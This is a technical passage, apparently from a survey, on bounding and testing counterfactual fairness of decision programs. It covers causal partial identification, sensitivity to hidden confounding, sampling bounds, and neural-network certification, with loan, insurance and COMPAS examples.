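These limits follow from older work on whether one event caused another. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, studied the share of people who would have an outcome if exposed to a cause and would not have it otherwise. They call this share the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS. With "being older" as the cause and a loan as the outcome, PNS is the share who would get a loan only as older applicants, or p − r. Tian and Pearl prove that

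max(0, p − q) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p, 1 − q),

and that nobody can improve these bounds without further data or assumptions. The deviation probability also includes people who would get a loan only as younger applicants, so it equals 2 × PNS + q − p. Inserting the two bounds gives the limits derived above.

The rates p and q describe what would happen if everyone were older or everyone were younger. An analyst can take them directly from each group's records only if no common factor influences both a person's group and their chances of a loan (no confounding). The loan model satisfies this condition because its background variables are independent. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing even part of the causal structure can tighten Tian and Pearl's bounds, because it rules out some of the couplings those bounds allow.

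The same theory can answer questions about people who have already received a decision. Under the score program, p = 3/7 of older applicants with an income of 5 get a loan, compared with q = 1/7 of younger ones. Without confounding, the share of successful older applicants who got the loan because of their age is at least 1 − q/p = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and it could be as high as 1. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible for an illness if exposure more than doubled the risk. The formula supports this rule when there is no confounding, since a doubled risk means that exposure was necessary in at least half of the cases.

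Tian and Pearl get a single number instead of a range if they assume monotonicity, which means that the cause never has the opposite effect on anyone. Epidemiologists call this "no prevention" because it means exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease. In the loan model, monotonicity would mean that being older never causes anyone to be denied a loan. No one would then get a loan only as a younger applicant, so r = q and the deviation probability would be exactly p − q, which is 0.186 for the score program and 0 for the mixed program.

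Monotonicity is plausible for the score program if one believes that nobody would live in a worse neighbourhood when older. It holds both when ranks are preserved and when people keep their zip codes where possible, which is why the table shows 0.186 in both rows. It is much harder to defend for the mixed program, whose threshold is higher for older people. Anyone with a score of 6 or 7 who kept the same zip code would lose the loan when older. Tian and Pearl's test can reveal violations of monotonicity, but without confounding it checks only that p is not smaller than q. The mixed program passes because p and q are equal, even though one person in seven would get a loan only when younger under the same-zip-code coupling.

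### Holding the zip code fixed

The coupling no longer matters if the analyst keeps each person's zip code at its actual value, an approach known as path-specific counterfactual fairness. Teuber and Beckert suggest that a lender might justify using the zip code if the applicant's house secures the loan. To hold the zip code fixed, they give it to the combined program as an additional public input, which takes the same value in both age groups.

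The score program then has a fairness spread of 0, because neither income nor zip code changes with age and the program doesn't use age itself. The mixed program makes different decisions when the score is 6 or 7. For older applicants, each of the seven zip codes gives such a score at two incomes, which makes 14 of 70 cases. For younger applicants there are only 13, because someone with a zip code of −3 would need an income of 9 or 10, and no one has an income of 10. Since 40% of people in the model are older and 60% are younger, the share with a deviating counterfactual is

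0.4 × 14/70 + 0.6 × 13/70 = 0.191,

which Teuber and Beckert report as 0.19.

This path-specific number requires no assumption about where people would have lived at another age. A lender could calculate it from applicants' ages, incomes and zip codes. It does depend slightly on the age distribution, as it would be 0.2 if all applicants were older and 0.186 if all were younger, whereas the 0.229 for the full causal model would be the same for any mix of ages. The path-specific number also leaves out any advantage older applicants get from living in better neighbourhoods, so using it replaces the untestable assumption with a judgement that this advantage is acceptable.

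### The car insurance model

For the car insurance surcharge, Teuber and Beckert report a fairness spread of 0.36 for the engine-only program and find the two-input program, which also uses gender, counterfactually fair. Both results rest on the equation

engine power = 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness.

An insurer can check the assumed coefficient of 3, because without confounding it equals the difference between the two groups' average engine power. If the true coefficient were 2, the share of drivers with a deviating counterfactual under the engine-only program would be 2/8 instead of 3/8. The two-input program subtracts 7.5 for gender to cancel an effect of exactly 3, so with a true coefficient of 2 it would subtract too much, and 1/8 of drivers would have a deviating counterfactual.

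The equation also contains a coupling that preserves ranks, so a driver with an unusually powerful engine for one gender would also have one for the other. An auditor who did not accept this assumption and knew only each driver's gender and engine power could only bound the deviation probability. For the engine-only program, which adds the surcharge for 68% of one group and 30% of the other, the bounds would be 0.375 and 0.98. For the two-input program, which adds it for 40% of each group, they would be 0 and 0.8. The reported results are close to the lower bound in both cases.

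Measuring aggressiveness would remove this uncertainty, provided that gender does not influence it. In the model, all drivers with the same gender and aggressiveness have the same engine power, so p and q are 0 or 1 at each level of aggressiveness, and the lower and upper limits are equal. But the assumption that gender does not influence aggressiveness is again a claim about individuals. Even if a study could show that men and women are equally aggressive on average, each person might still have been more or less aggressive as a member of the other group.

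### What rounding can hide

Rounding aggressiveness to hundredths accounts for most of the gap between the reported 0.36 and the exact 0.375. If aggressiveness can take the 101 values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the engine-only program treats the genders differently at the 37 values from 0.33 to 0.69, and 37/101 ≈ 0.366. Teuber and Beckert may have dropped the third decimal to get 0.36.

Rounding is harmless for a result of this size. The number of grid values inside an interval differs by less than one from the number expected from its width, so the error is only about 0.01. But the same error can hide a small group of people entirely. The fitted version of the two-input program treats the genders differently only when aggressiveness is between about 0.5650 and 0.5675, so whether a count includes any of these drivers depends on the grid.

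| Step between values | Values with a deviating counterfactual | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 101 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 2 of 1,001 | 0.0020 |
| 0.0001 | 25 of 10,001 | 0.0025 |
| No rounding | | 0.0025 |

Among a million drivers, about 2,500 would have a deviating counterfactual under a program that appears perfectly fair on the coarsest grid. Rounding can also make the share too high. If the narrow range had included 0.57, the coarsest grid would have put the share at 1/101, about four times the correct value. Repeating the count with a finer grid would reveal either error. For a formula this simple, arithmetic is enough to show that the program doesn't cancel gender's effect exactly, since it subtracts 7.49 instead of the required 3 × 2.48 = 7.44.

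## What can be bounded when the causal model is not known?

An auditor often has records of people's groups, features and decisions, but no equations for how the features depend on the group. The auditor may also have a causal diagram, which shows what influences what but not how strongly. Many sets of equations fit the same records but imply different counterfactual effects. Partial identification means finding the smallest and largest of these effects.

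### Sorting people into response types

Suppose a lender gives a loan to everyone with a high credit score and to nobody else. The two groups are equally large, and 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 have a high score. The auditor knows the whole program, but not what anyone's score would have been in the other group.

A person's background b may include any number of unrecorded circumstances, but together they can affect the score in only four ways, called response types, because the score is either high or low in each of the two groups. We assume for now that no hidden factor influences both a person's group and their score, so each type is equally common in both groups.

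Let t be the share of people who would have a high score only in group 1. The two rates in the records then determine the other shares: 0.6 − t would have a high score in both groups, t − 0.3 only in group 0, and 0.7 − t in neither. No share can be negative, so t lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

| Response type | Score in group 0 | Score in group 1 | Share if t = 0.3 | Share if t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
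| Never | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Only in group 1 | low | high | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Only in group 0 | high | low | 0 | 0.3 |
| Always | high | high | 0.3 | 0 |

Both columns of shares reproduce the lender's records exactly. The deviation probability is the combined share of the two "only" types, 2t − 0.3, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the coupling. The formula used for the loan model gives the same limits, but response types also work for larger diagrams.

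A hidden common cause widens the range further. If the protected attribute is religion, for example, the region where people grew up might influence both their religion and their credit score. The types could then be more common in one group than in the other, so there are eight unknown shares instead of four. The records could come from a population in which 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 are of the "always" type and everyone else is of the "never" type, so nobody has a deviating counterfactual. They could also come from a population made up only of the two "only" types, in which everybody has one. Without further assumptions, the deviation probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

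### The linear programme

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extends this calculation to any causal diagram whose variables have finitely many values, building on the response types that Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994.

1. List the response types of every variable in the diagram. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause has 4 types. With two such causes it has 16, and with three it has 256.
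2. Combine one type for each variable. A combination determines a person's whole record, as well as what the record would have been after any intervention.
3. Give each combination an unknown share of the population. For every possible record, the shares of the combinations that produce it must add up to that record's share in the data.
4. Write the counterfactual effect as a sum of these shares, and let a computer find its minimum and maximum.

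In symbols, with q for the unknown shares, the problem is to

minimise and maximise Pr[ D(1) = yes | facts ] − Pr[ D(0) = yes | facts ]

subject to: the sum of q over all combinations that produce a record = that record's share in the data, all q ≥ 0, and all q add up to 1.

Here "facts" stands for whatever the auditor knows about the people in question. The program contains only sums of unknown shares, multiplied at most by known numbers, so it is linear, and standard software can solve it exactly. The response types cover every model that fits the diagram, so no other method can find tighter limits from the same information. (Ruling out hidden common causes means that the types of different variables must be independent. This can introduce products of unknown shares, and the problem is then no longer linear.)

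"PC" stands for "path-specific counterfactual". The auditor chooses which facts to condition on and which causal paths may transmit the change of group. Conditioning on all of a person's features and including all paths gives counterfactual fairness. Wu and colleagues show that six other causal definitions of fairness are also special cases.

Their test uses a tolerance τ and has three possible verdicts:

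- fair, if both limits lie between −τ and τ
- unfair, if the lower limit is above τ or the upper limit is below −τ
- undetermined in all other cases

The table below shows the test applied to the lender, with τ = 0.1 and no hidden common cause. Because the program is deterministic, the absolute value of the effect is the share of these people with a deviating counterfactual.

| Group and score | Actual decision | Smallest effect | Largest effect | Verdict |
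|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, high | loan | 0.5 | 1 | unfair |
| Group 1, low | no loan | −0.75 | 0 | undetermined |
| Group 0, high | loan | −1 | 0 | undetermined |
| Group 0, low | no loan | 0.43 | 0.86 | unfair |

At least 43% of the rejected members of group 0 would have received a loan if they had been in group 1, whatever the coupling. If an unrestricted hidden common cause were allowed, all four verdicts would be "undetermined".

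Wu and colleagues found the same contrast in simulated data, where they knew the true effects. They examined four sets of people. With a hidden common cause, the limits for one set were −0.45 and 0.55, around a true effect of 0.15. All four true effects fell inside their limits, which they present as a validation. But each interval is exactly 1 wide, the width that results from subtracting a known approval rate from one that could be anything from 0 to 1, so the records and the diagram did not narrow the range of the counterfactual rate at all.

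Without a hidden common cause, the limits were much closer together.

| Set of people | True effect | Limits | Verdict for τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | undetermined |
| 2 | −0.056 | −0.078 to −0.021 | fair |
| 3 | 0.232 | 0.128 to 0.285 | unfair |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.011 to 0.150 | undetermined |

Wu and colleagues also tested their method on Adult, a dataset of census records often used in fairness research. They divided people into eight sets by age, education and marital status. At a tolerance of 0.1, their limits imply that four sets were treated unfairly and one fairly, while three remain undetermined. An earlier method by three of the same researchers gave wider limits, but would have changed only one verdict, from unfair to undetermined.

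The number of response types grows so quickly with the number of causes that large diagrams are infeasible to analyze, although Wu and colleagues note that only some variables need types. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), a thesis from the Technical University of Munich, compares several bounding algorithms in thousands of simulations and includes an open-source package, CausalBoundingEngine, for running them.

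### Learning the diagram and sampling the rest

The linear programme needs a diagram as input and treats the shares in the data as exact. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method that does neither. It starts with the Fast Causal Inference algorithm, which tests which variables are independent of each other, either among everyone in the data or among people who are alike in other respects. The algorithm returns a set of diagrams consistent with the results, including some with hidden common causes. The analyst then removes any that contradict background knowledge, such as a diagram in which a criminal record influences age.

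For each remaining diagram, a sampling procedure explores the models that fit the records:

1. Treat each hidden variable as having a finite number of states. If a hidden variable is linked to four yes-or-no variables, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 states are enough. Rho and colleagues prove that this does not exclude any possible value of the effect.
2. Start with random equations and equal probabilities for all hidden states.
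3. For every record, draw a hidden state that could have produced it, and adjust the equations to match.
4. Count how often each state occurs, and draw new probabilities for the states based on these counts.
5. Compute the counterfactual effect in the resulting model.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 thousands of times, discard the early rounds, and sort the computed effects. Dropping the lowest and the highest 2.5% leaves a 95% interval.

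Rho and colleagues describe this interval as covering 95% of all models that could have generated the data. That percentage depends on the prior, the probability assigned to each model before the analysis, and the records cannot correct the prior where they do not distinguish between models. In the lending example, if the prior makes all values of t from 0.3 to 0.6 equally likely, the 95% interval for the deviation probability would be 0.315 to 0.885 even with unlimited records, although every value from 0.3 to 0.9 is consistent with them. A prior that favoured small values of t would give a different interval from the same data. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled effects to approximate the full range.

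If several diagrams remain, each contributes the same number of samples, so with 50 diagrams each supplies 2%. If only one diagram implied a large positive effect, the 95% interval would exclude that effect even though it is consistent with the records.

Rho and colleagues tested the method on one simulated dataset of 50,000 records, and the 95% intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. A test on one dataset can reveal a serious error, but it cannot show how often the intervals contain the true effects.

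### Which part of the uncertainty more records would remove

An interval can be wide because the auditor has too few records or because different causal models fit the records equally well. More records help only with the first problem. If the lender's approval rates came from a sample, the upper and lower bounds on the deviation probability would each need a margin for sampling error.

| Records per group | Range of the deviation probability with 95% margins |
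|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 to 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 to 0.90 |

Collecting more than 10,000 records per group would hardly change the result. The auditor could narrow the range further only by recording additional variables or defending an assumption about the coupling.

Solving the linear programme with the recorded shares gives the range that would remain even with unlimited data, if those shares were exact. Varying the shares within their sampling error then shows the auditor how far the limits move. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals combine both kinds of uncertainty. The width of an interval alone therefore does not show whether more records would be worth collecting.

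### Race, age and sex in COMPAS scores

Rho and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica published a set of these scores in 2016, with each defendant's race, sex, age, criminal history and current charge. It found that the scores overestimated the risk more often for black defendants than for white ones.

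To keep the computation manageable, Rho and colleagues reduced every variable to two values. A score above 5 counted as high. Race was African-American or other, age was under or over 30, the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and the number of prior offences was at most 2 or more than 2. Although the method can combine many diagrams, they used only one for each protected attribute. They ruled out arrows between the protected attributes, from the criminal record to those attributes, and from the charge to the number of priors. They allowed hidden common causes wherever these were consistent with the data. For each analysis, they discarded the first 2,000 rounds of sampling and kept 4,000 samples.

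They split the gap in high scores between groups into three parts. The direct effect is the change in the chance of a high score when the protected attribute changes but the charge and the priors do not. The indirect effect comes only from changes in the charge and the priors. The spurious effect is the difference that would remain if everyone had the same value of the protected attribute, so it reflects common causes. In the following table, the gap compares African-American with other defendants, people over 30 with younger people, and men with women. The direct effect is for people over 30 or male if they were treated as under 30 or female. The indirect effect is for the same people but in the opposite direction, towards the record that goes with being over 30 or male.

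| | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.254 |
| Age | 0.033 to 0.451 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 | −0.202 |
| Sex | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 | 0.063 |

The zeros in the row for race come from the diagram, which contains no causal path from race to the score. Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. Because changing race in this diagram would change nobody's score, the spurious effect is the recorded gap with a margin for sampling error. But Rho and colleagues describe this effect as the increase that a non-African-American defendant would face had they "been African-American", which contradicts their diagram. They argue that the gap should still count as unfair, because an algorithm can use a common cause such as a zip code to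 discriminate.

The result for race depends on the assumption that hidden common causes explain the whole association between race and criminal record. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* analysed the same court records under the opposite assumption, that there are no hidden variables and that race can influence the record. It tested three classifiers that predicted reoffending without using race as an input. Changing white defendants to black in the learned causal models turned 27% to 42% of the low-risk predictions into high-risk ones, depending on the classifier. These were newly trained classifiers, not the COMPAS score, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But in each case, an assumption about hidden causes determined whether race had any effect, and the records cannot confirm either assumption.

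For one classifier, the 95% interval was 0.288 to 0.288. It was this narrow because it covered only uncertainty about which of 352 diagrams without hidden causes is right. It excluded the effects of hidden common causes and of the coupling, which the study fixed by using linear equations.

Rho and colleagues report that being over 30 has a negative direct effect. The table is consistent with this, since treating people over 30 as younger raises their chance of a high score. However, their interval for the change from under 30 to over 30 is −0.235 to 0.001, which just includes zero, and their interval for the direct effect averaged over everyone is −0.004 to 0.098, which is mostly positive. These calculations hold the criminal record at different values, so their results need not agree exactly, but they leave the sign of the effect in doubt.

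The counterfactual effects among people with the same charge and number of priors come closest to the definition by Kusner and colleagues.

| Change | Prior offences | Charge | Effect on the chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 to over 30 | more than 2 | misdemeanour | 0.029 to 0.367 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | more than 2 | felony | 0.012 to 0.254 |
| Female to male | at most 2 | misdemeanour | 0.079 to 0.474 |
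| Female to male | at most 2 | felony | −0.063 to 0.310 |
| Female to male | more than 2 | misdemeanour | −0.356 to 0.066 |
| Female to male | more than 2 | felony | −0.408 to −0.020 |

Four of the six intervals exclude zero, so if the diagrams are right, some people probably have deviating counterfactuals. But with Wu and colleagues' tolerance of 0.1, all six verdicts would be "undetermined". For younger people with at most two priors, the sampling did not produce a stable result. There was also a problem in the analysis of sex, where the share of women with high scores was mostly between 0.30 and 0.36 in the sampled models, although the records fix it at about 0.315.

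### How strong would a hidden common cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis is a middle option between ruling out hidden common causes and allowing arbitrarily strong ones. The analyst assumes a limit on their strength and varies that limit to see how the results change.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, start with a predictor that is fair under a guessed model, in which the error terms of different features are independent. They then assume that a hidden common cause makes the errors correlated, and compute how unfair the predictor would be. Raising p_max, the largest correlation they allow, admits more models, so the worst case can only stay the same or get worse. They applied the method to law school records and to data from Britain's National Health Service. In their equations, each feature is the effect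 of its causes plus an error, which fixes the coupling by preserving ranks. The method therefore examines hidden common causes of the features, but not the possibility that ranks change between groups.

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) avoids this restriction on the equations. It uses a parameter Γ ≥ 1 that, with two groups, limits how many times more common any hidden circumstance can be in one group than in the other, among people with the same observed common causes. Γ = 1 means that there is no hidden common cause, and Γ = 2 allows a circumstance to be up to twice as common in one group.

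This limit gives the following ranges for the lending example. The average effect is the share of all people who would get a loan if they were in group 1, minus the share who would if they were in group 0.

| Γ | Average effect | Deviation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 to 0.417 | 0.125 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.475 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | −0.133 to 0.533 | 0 to 1 |
| No limit | −0.35 to 0.65 | 0 to 1 |

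At Γ = 2, the group may have no effect. High scores are twice as common in group 1, so a hidden circumstance that is twice as common there and always leads to a high score could explain the whole gap. If an auditor reports that the finding holds for every Γ below 2, readers can debate whether such a strong hidden factor is plausible. The deviation probability has a wide range even at Γ = 1, because Γ does not restrict the coupling.

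Schröder and colleagues derive such bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious effects, and note that these concern a different notion from counterfactual fairness. They also train neural networks to predict accurately while keeping the worst case of each effect below a chosen threshold. On simulated data with a hidden common cause, the bounds on the indirect effect were −0.25 and −0.14 for an ordinary network, −0.04 and −0.02 for a network trained as if there were no hidden causes, and −0.02 and −0.01 for the new method. On data about American drug offenders, an ordinary network predicted much longer prison sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while theirs predicted similar sentences for both groups. The true causal effects in that data are unknown, so similar predictions do not prove that the network is fair.

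The guarantee holds only if the chosen Γ is large enough. Schröder and colleagues recommend basing it on expert knowledge or on rules of thumb derived from the data, but the strength of an unrecorded cause can't be determined from data. Simpler fairness measures have a similar problem. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman, 2024) examined common parity measures on 14 datasets and found that even minor biases in the data could undermine fairness assessments.

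### What a partly known diagram still permits

An auditor who cannot usefully bound an effect may still be able to show that it is zero. A program that uses no descendants of g is always counterfactually fair, so the auditor only needs to know which features are descendants of g.

Records often don't determine the direction of every arrow in a causal diagram. If g and a grade are related, but unrelated among students with the same study time, the records fit three diagrams equally well: a chain from g through study time to the grade, the reverse chain, and one in which study time influences both g and the grade. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore sorts features into definite descendants of g, which g influences in every diagram that fits the records; definite non-descendants, which it influences in none; and possible descendants,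 which it influences in some but not all.

They prove that there are no possible descendants if nothing in the diagram influences g, as is usually the case for sex. In the example, the arrow between g and study time must then point to study time. The arrow between study time and the grade must point to the grade, because if the grade influenced study time instead, g and the grade would be unrelated in the records as a whole. An analyst can then choose features as safely as if the full diagram were known.

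Zuo and colleagues tested this on the records of 395 mathematics students. In the learned diagram, sex had four descendants: study time, going out, and alcohol consumption on weekdays and at weekends. A model that left out sex and these four features predicted grades with a root-mean-square error of 3.51, compared with 3.49 for a model that used everything. Fairness reduced accuracy far more in their simulations, where the protected attribute g could have causes and many features were possible but not definite descendants of g. With ten variables, the average error was 0.62 for a model that used all features and 1.14 for one that used only definite non-descendants. Adding the possible descendants reduced the error to 1.03 but sometimes made the predictions unfair.

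These guarantees require a correct learned diagram and no hidden common causes. With 395 students, a weak influence of sex on some other feature could easily go undetected, and the method would then treat that feature as safe. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* shows that a single arrow can greatly change the result. In simulated data with two features, one classifier changed 59.5% of its negative predictions when the protected attribute changed. The figure fell to 0.3%, with a 95% interval of 0 to 4.8%, when the analysis ruled out an arrow from that attribute to one of the features on the same data. A narrow interval is therefore no evidence that the assumption behind it is correct.

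With many variables, even a partly directed diagram is hard to learn, because the number of independence tests grows quickly and errors accumulate. In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) reduces the number of tests by grouping variables into clusters, such as all medical test results, and learning only the arrows between clusters. For each diagram that fits, an algorithm finds a set of clusters to adjust for when estimating the effect of the protected attribute. Training then reduces the largest unfairness across these sets, at least one of which is correct if the assumptions hold.

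Chikahara's method also assumes no hidden common causes, and it compares average predictions for groups after an intervention. Opposite changes in individual decisions can cancel out in these averages, so the method does not bound the deviation probability.

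## How is the test run on trained models too large to analyse in full?

An auditor who has a causal model can estimate the deviation probability without analysing a program's code. The auditor runs the combined program Q for a random sample of people and counts those with a deviating counterfactual. This works even for neural networks with millions of parameters, which are far too large for model counting, because the auditor only needs to run the network.

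1. Draw a background b at random from the causal model.
2. For every group g, compute the inputs u that this person would have in g, and run the network on g and u.
3. Record a 1 if any two groups get different decisions, and a 0 if all groups get the same one.
4. Repeat these steps for n people. The share of 1s is the estimate.

### How many people to draw

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a random sample is misleading. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, give it as an example of such a limit, although their own fairness verifier uses a different inequality. If n is the number of independent draws and ε is the largest acceptable error, Hoeffding's inequality is

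Pr[ | estimate − true share | > ε ] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right side to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and an error of at most 0.01, this is 3.6889 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4, so 18,445 draws are enough. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. The number of draws does not depend on the size of the network, which affects only how long each run takes.

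Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true share, so its bound is loose when deviations are rare. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 people and finds no deviation. If the true share were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% for every p above 0.000998. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the share is at most about 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper limit of 0.022 from the same sample.

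An exact binomial interval extends this reasoning to any number of deviations. Its lower limit is the share of deviations that would give a 2.5% chance of observing at least as many as were found, and its upper limit is the share that would give a 2.5% chance of observing at most that many. The table compares the two methods for 3,000 draws at 95% confidence.

| Deviations found | Estimate | Hoeffding interval | Exact binomial interval |
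|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.025 | 0 to 0.0012 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0 to 0.026 | 0.0002 to 0.0029 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.035 | 0.0068 to 0.0142 |
| 1,125 | 0.375 | 0.350 to 0.400 | 0.358 to 0.393 |

(The upper limit in the first row is 0.0012 instead of 0.001 because a two-sided interval reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction.)

Finding no deviations in a sample does not prove that the program has none. Under the fitted version of the two-input insurance program, about 0.25% of drivers have a deviating counterfactual. A sample of 1,000 drivers would include none of them about 8% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 would include none less than 0.1% of the time.

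An accurate overall estimate can also be imprecise for a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a sample of 18,445 people includes about 184 of its members, and the margin of error for that group alone is ±0.1. The auditor can avoid this by drawing a separate sample from the group. Sampling more people does not correct an error in the causal model or determine its coupling.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

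Often an auditor only wants to know whether the share of people with a deviating counterfactual is below some limit, such as 1%. If the true share is a third, a few dozen draws can be enough to show that it is above the limit. But an auditor who checks the result repeatedly and stops once it looks conclusive can no longer rely on Hoeffding's inequality, because each check adds another chance of drawing the wrong conclusion from an unlucky sample. With two checks, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to 90%.

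Bastani and colleagues solve this with a margin of error that holds at all sample sizes at once:

ε(n) = √( [ 0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) × ln(24/δ) ] / n ).

The tool VeriFair updates the estimate and its margin as it draws samples, and stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the limit. For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives roughly the following numbers of draws.

| True share | Draws needed |
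|---|---|
| 0.375 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 63,000 |
| 0.011 | 6.5 million |
| exactly 0.01 | never stops |
| 0 | 63,000 |

The last row shows a weakness of this margin, which doesn't narrow when deviations are rare. If an auditor fixes the sample size in advance, just 299 draws with no deviations are enough to put the exact upper limit below 1%.

The largest test of VeriFair used one neural network that recognises drawings of dogs and others that generate them, with about 16 million parameters in total. Bastani and colleagues tested whether the classifier recognised drawings from outside the United States at least 85% as often as American ones. VeriFair returned a negative result after 28,000 samples and about ten minutes, with an error probability of at most one in ten billion. The actual ratio was about 59%. When they lowered the required ratio to 60%, VeriFair took 84 hours to return a result,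 and at 59% it had still not stopped after 96 hours.

That experiment tested equal opportunity, which compares how often qualified members of each group get a yes. Bastani and colleagues also checked demographic parity on 39 small problems and a path-specific causal criterion on three of them. They say VeriFair can support counterfactual fairness, but they did not test this. Their path-specific criterion compares average rates in two separately drawn samples, so opposite changes in individual decisions can cancel out. To bound the deviation probability, an auditor would have to give VeriFair the 1s and 0s from step 3, which requires no new theory because the tool accepts any yes-or-no variable.

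### Proving that a network passes the flip test

Sampling doesn't show what happens to people outside the sample. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) instead proves results for whole regions of inputs. It checks the flip test, which changes the protected attribute and holds every other attribute fixed. One of its credit datasets allows more than 435 trillion different applicants, too many to test one by one.

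1. FairQuant starts with a region that contains all inputs, described by a range for each feature.
2. It computes an upper and a lower bound on the network's output in this region, once for each group. The bounds may be too wide but never too narrow.
3. If the output is above the cut-off for both groups, or below it for both, everyone in the region passes the flip test. If it is above the cut-off for one group and below it for the other, everyone in the region fails.
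4. In all other cases, FairQuant splits the region along the feature that appears to influence the output most, and repeats steps 2 and 3 for each half.

In a small example, a network makes hiring decisions from gender, an interview score from 1 to 5 and up to five years of experience. It hires applicants whose output is above 0. Over all inputs, the output is bounded between −0.2 and 2.64 for women and between −0.8 and 2.37 for men. Both ranges include 0, so these bounds don't show whether gender changes any decisions. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the output is at least 1.49 for women and 1.0 for men, so all these applicants are hired. They make up 40% of the possible combinations of score and experience. Splitting the inputs further shows that gender does not change the decision for anyone with a score of 3, which covers another 20%. Half of the remaining 12 combinations lead to different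 decisions for men and women.

FairQuant stops splitting a region after 20 splits, or after 15 if a quick search finds someone who fails the test. Anything still unresolved at that point counts as undecided. Kim and colleagues applied the tool to 32 networks.

| Data and protected attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons in the largest | Certified share of inputs | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
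| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 300 | 84% to 96% | 4% to 16% |
| German credit, age | 5 | 124 | 33% to 99.8% | 0.2% to 67% |
| Adult income, gender | 12 | 200 | 19% to 91% | 9% to 81% |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 10,000 | 97% to 98% | 0% |

The tool found people who failed the flip test in every network. For the COMPAS networks, it proved that the remaining 2% to 3% of inputs all fail. The network with 10,000 hidden neurons took 101 seconds, while Fairify, an earlier certifier, ran out of memory on it. No COMPAS inputs remained undecided, probably because the data have only six input features, compared with 13 to 20 in the other datasets.

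For the Adult network with the lowest certified share, the share of inputs that fail could be anything from just above 0 to 81%. Random sampling would estimate this share far more precisely, but the proof is useful because it identifies particular people whose decision certainly does not change, such as all applicants with an interview score of 3 or more.

The percentages treat all combinations of features as equally common, as XCount does for decision trees. Kim and colleagues note that users could replace this assumption with a realistic distribution.

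### Training a network to pass

Certifiers do not repair a network that fails. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to make the network fair from the start. They begin with a network whose weights are random and close to zero, which is easy to verify but of little practical use. They then use Fairify to prove that it passes the flip test for every input, which took between 2 and 38 minutes for six datasets.

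During training, the algorithm adds noise to the protected attribute using randomised response. Each time it uses a record, it keeps the person's real group with a certain probability and otherwise substitutes another. This probability is set so that, on average, the group has no influence on how the weights change.

Each of the main networks has five hidden layers with 124 neurons in total, and another network has about 8.4 million parameters. The table compares some of the main networks with ordinarily trained networks on held-out test records.

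| Data and protected attribute | Ordinary training: records that pass | Ordinary training: accuracy | Zhang and Sun: records that pass | Zhang and Sun: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 96.4% | 83.3% | 100% | 83.2% |
| Health insurance claims, gender | 64.1% | 80.7% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Law school, gender | 25.6% | 84.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 90.1% | 72.5% | 100% | 67.8% |

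Zhang and Sun's theorem shows only that a training step is expected to preserve fairness, so the group can still have a small influence after any actual step. This is weaker than their description of the trained networks as formally proven fair. They verified the starting networks but only tested the trained ones.

The German credit data provided only 200 test records, so a perfect result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, the exact binomial limit. For the 6,512 census records, the limit is 0.05%.

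Leaving the protected attribute out of the network is an easier way to pass the flip test for every input. Zhang and Sun do not compare against such a network, so their results do not show what the more complicated training adds.

### When these certificates match the causal test

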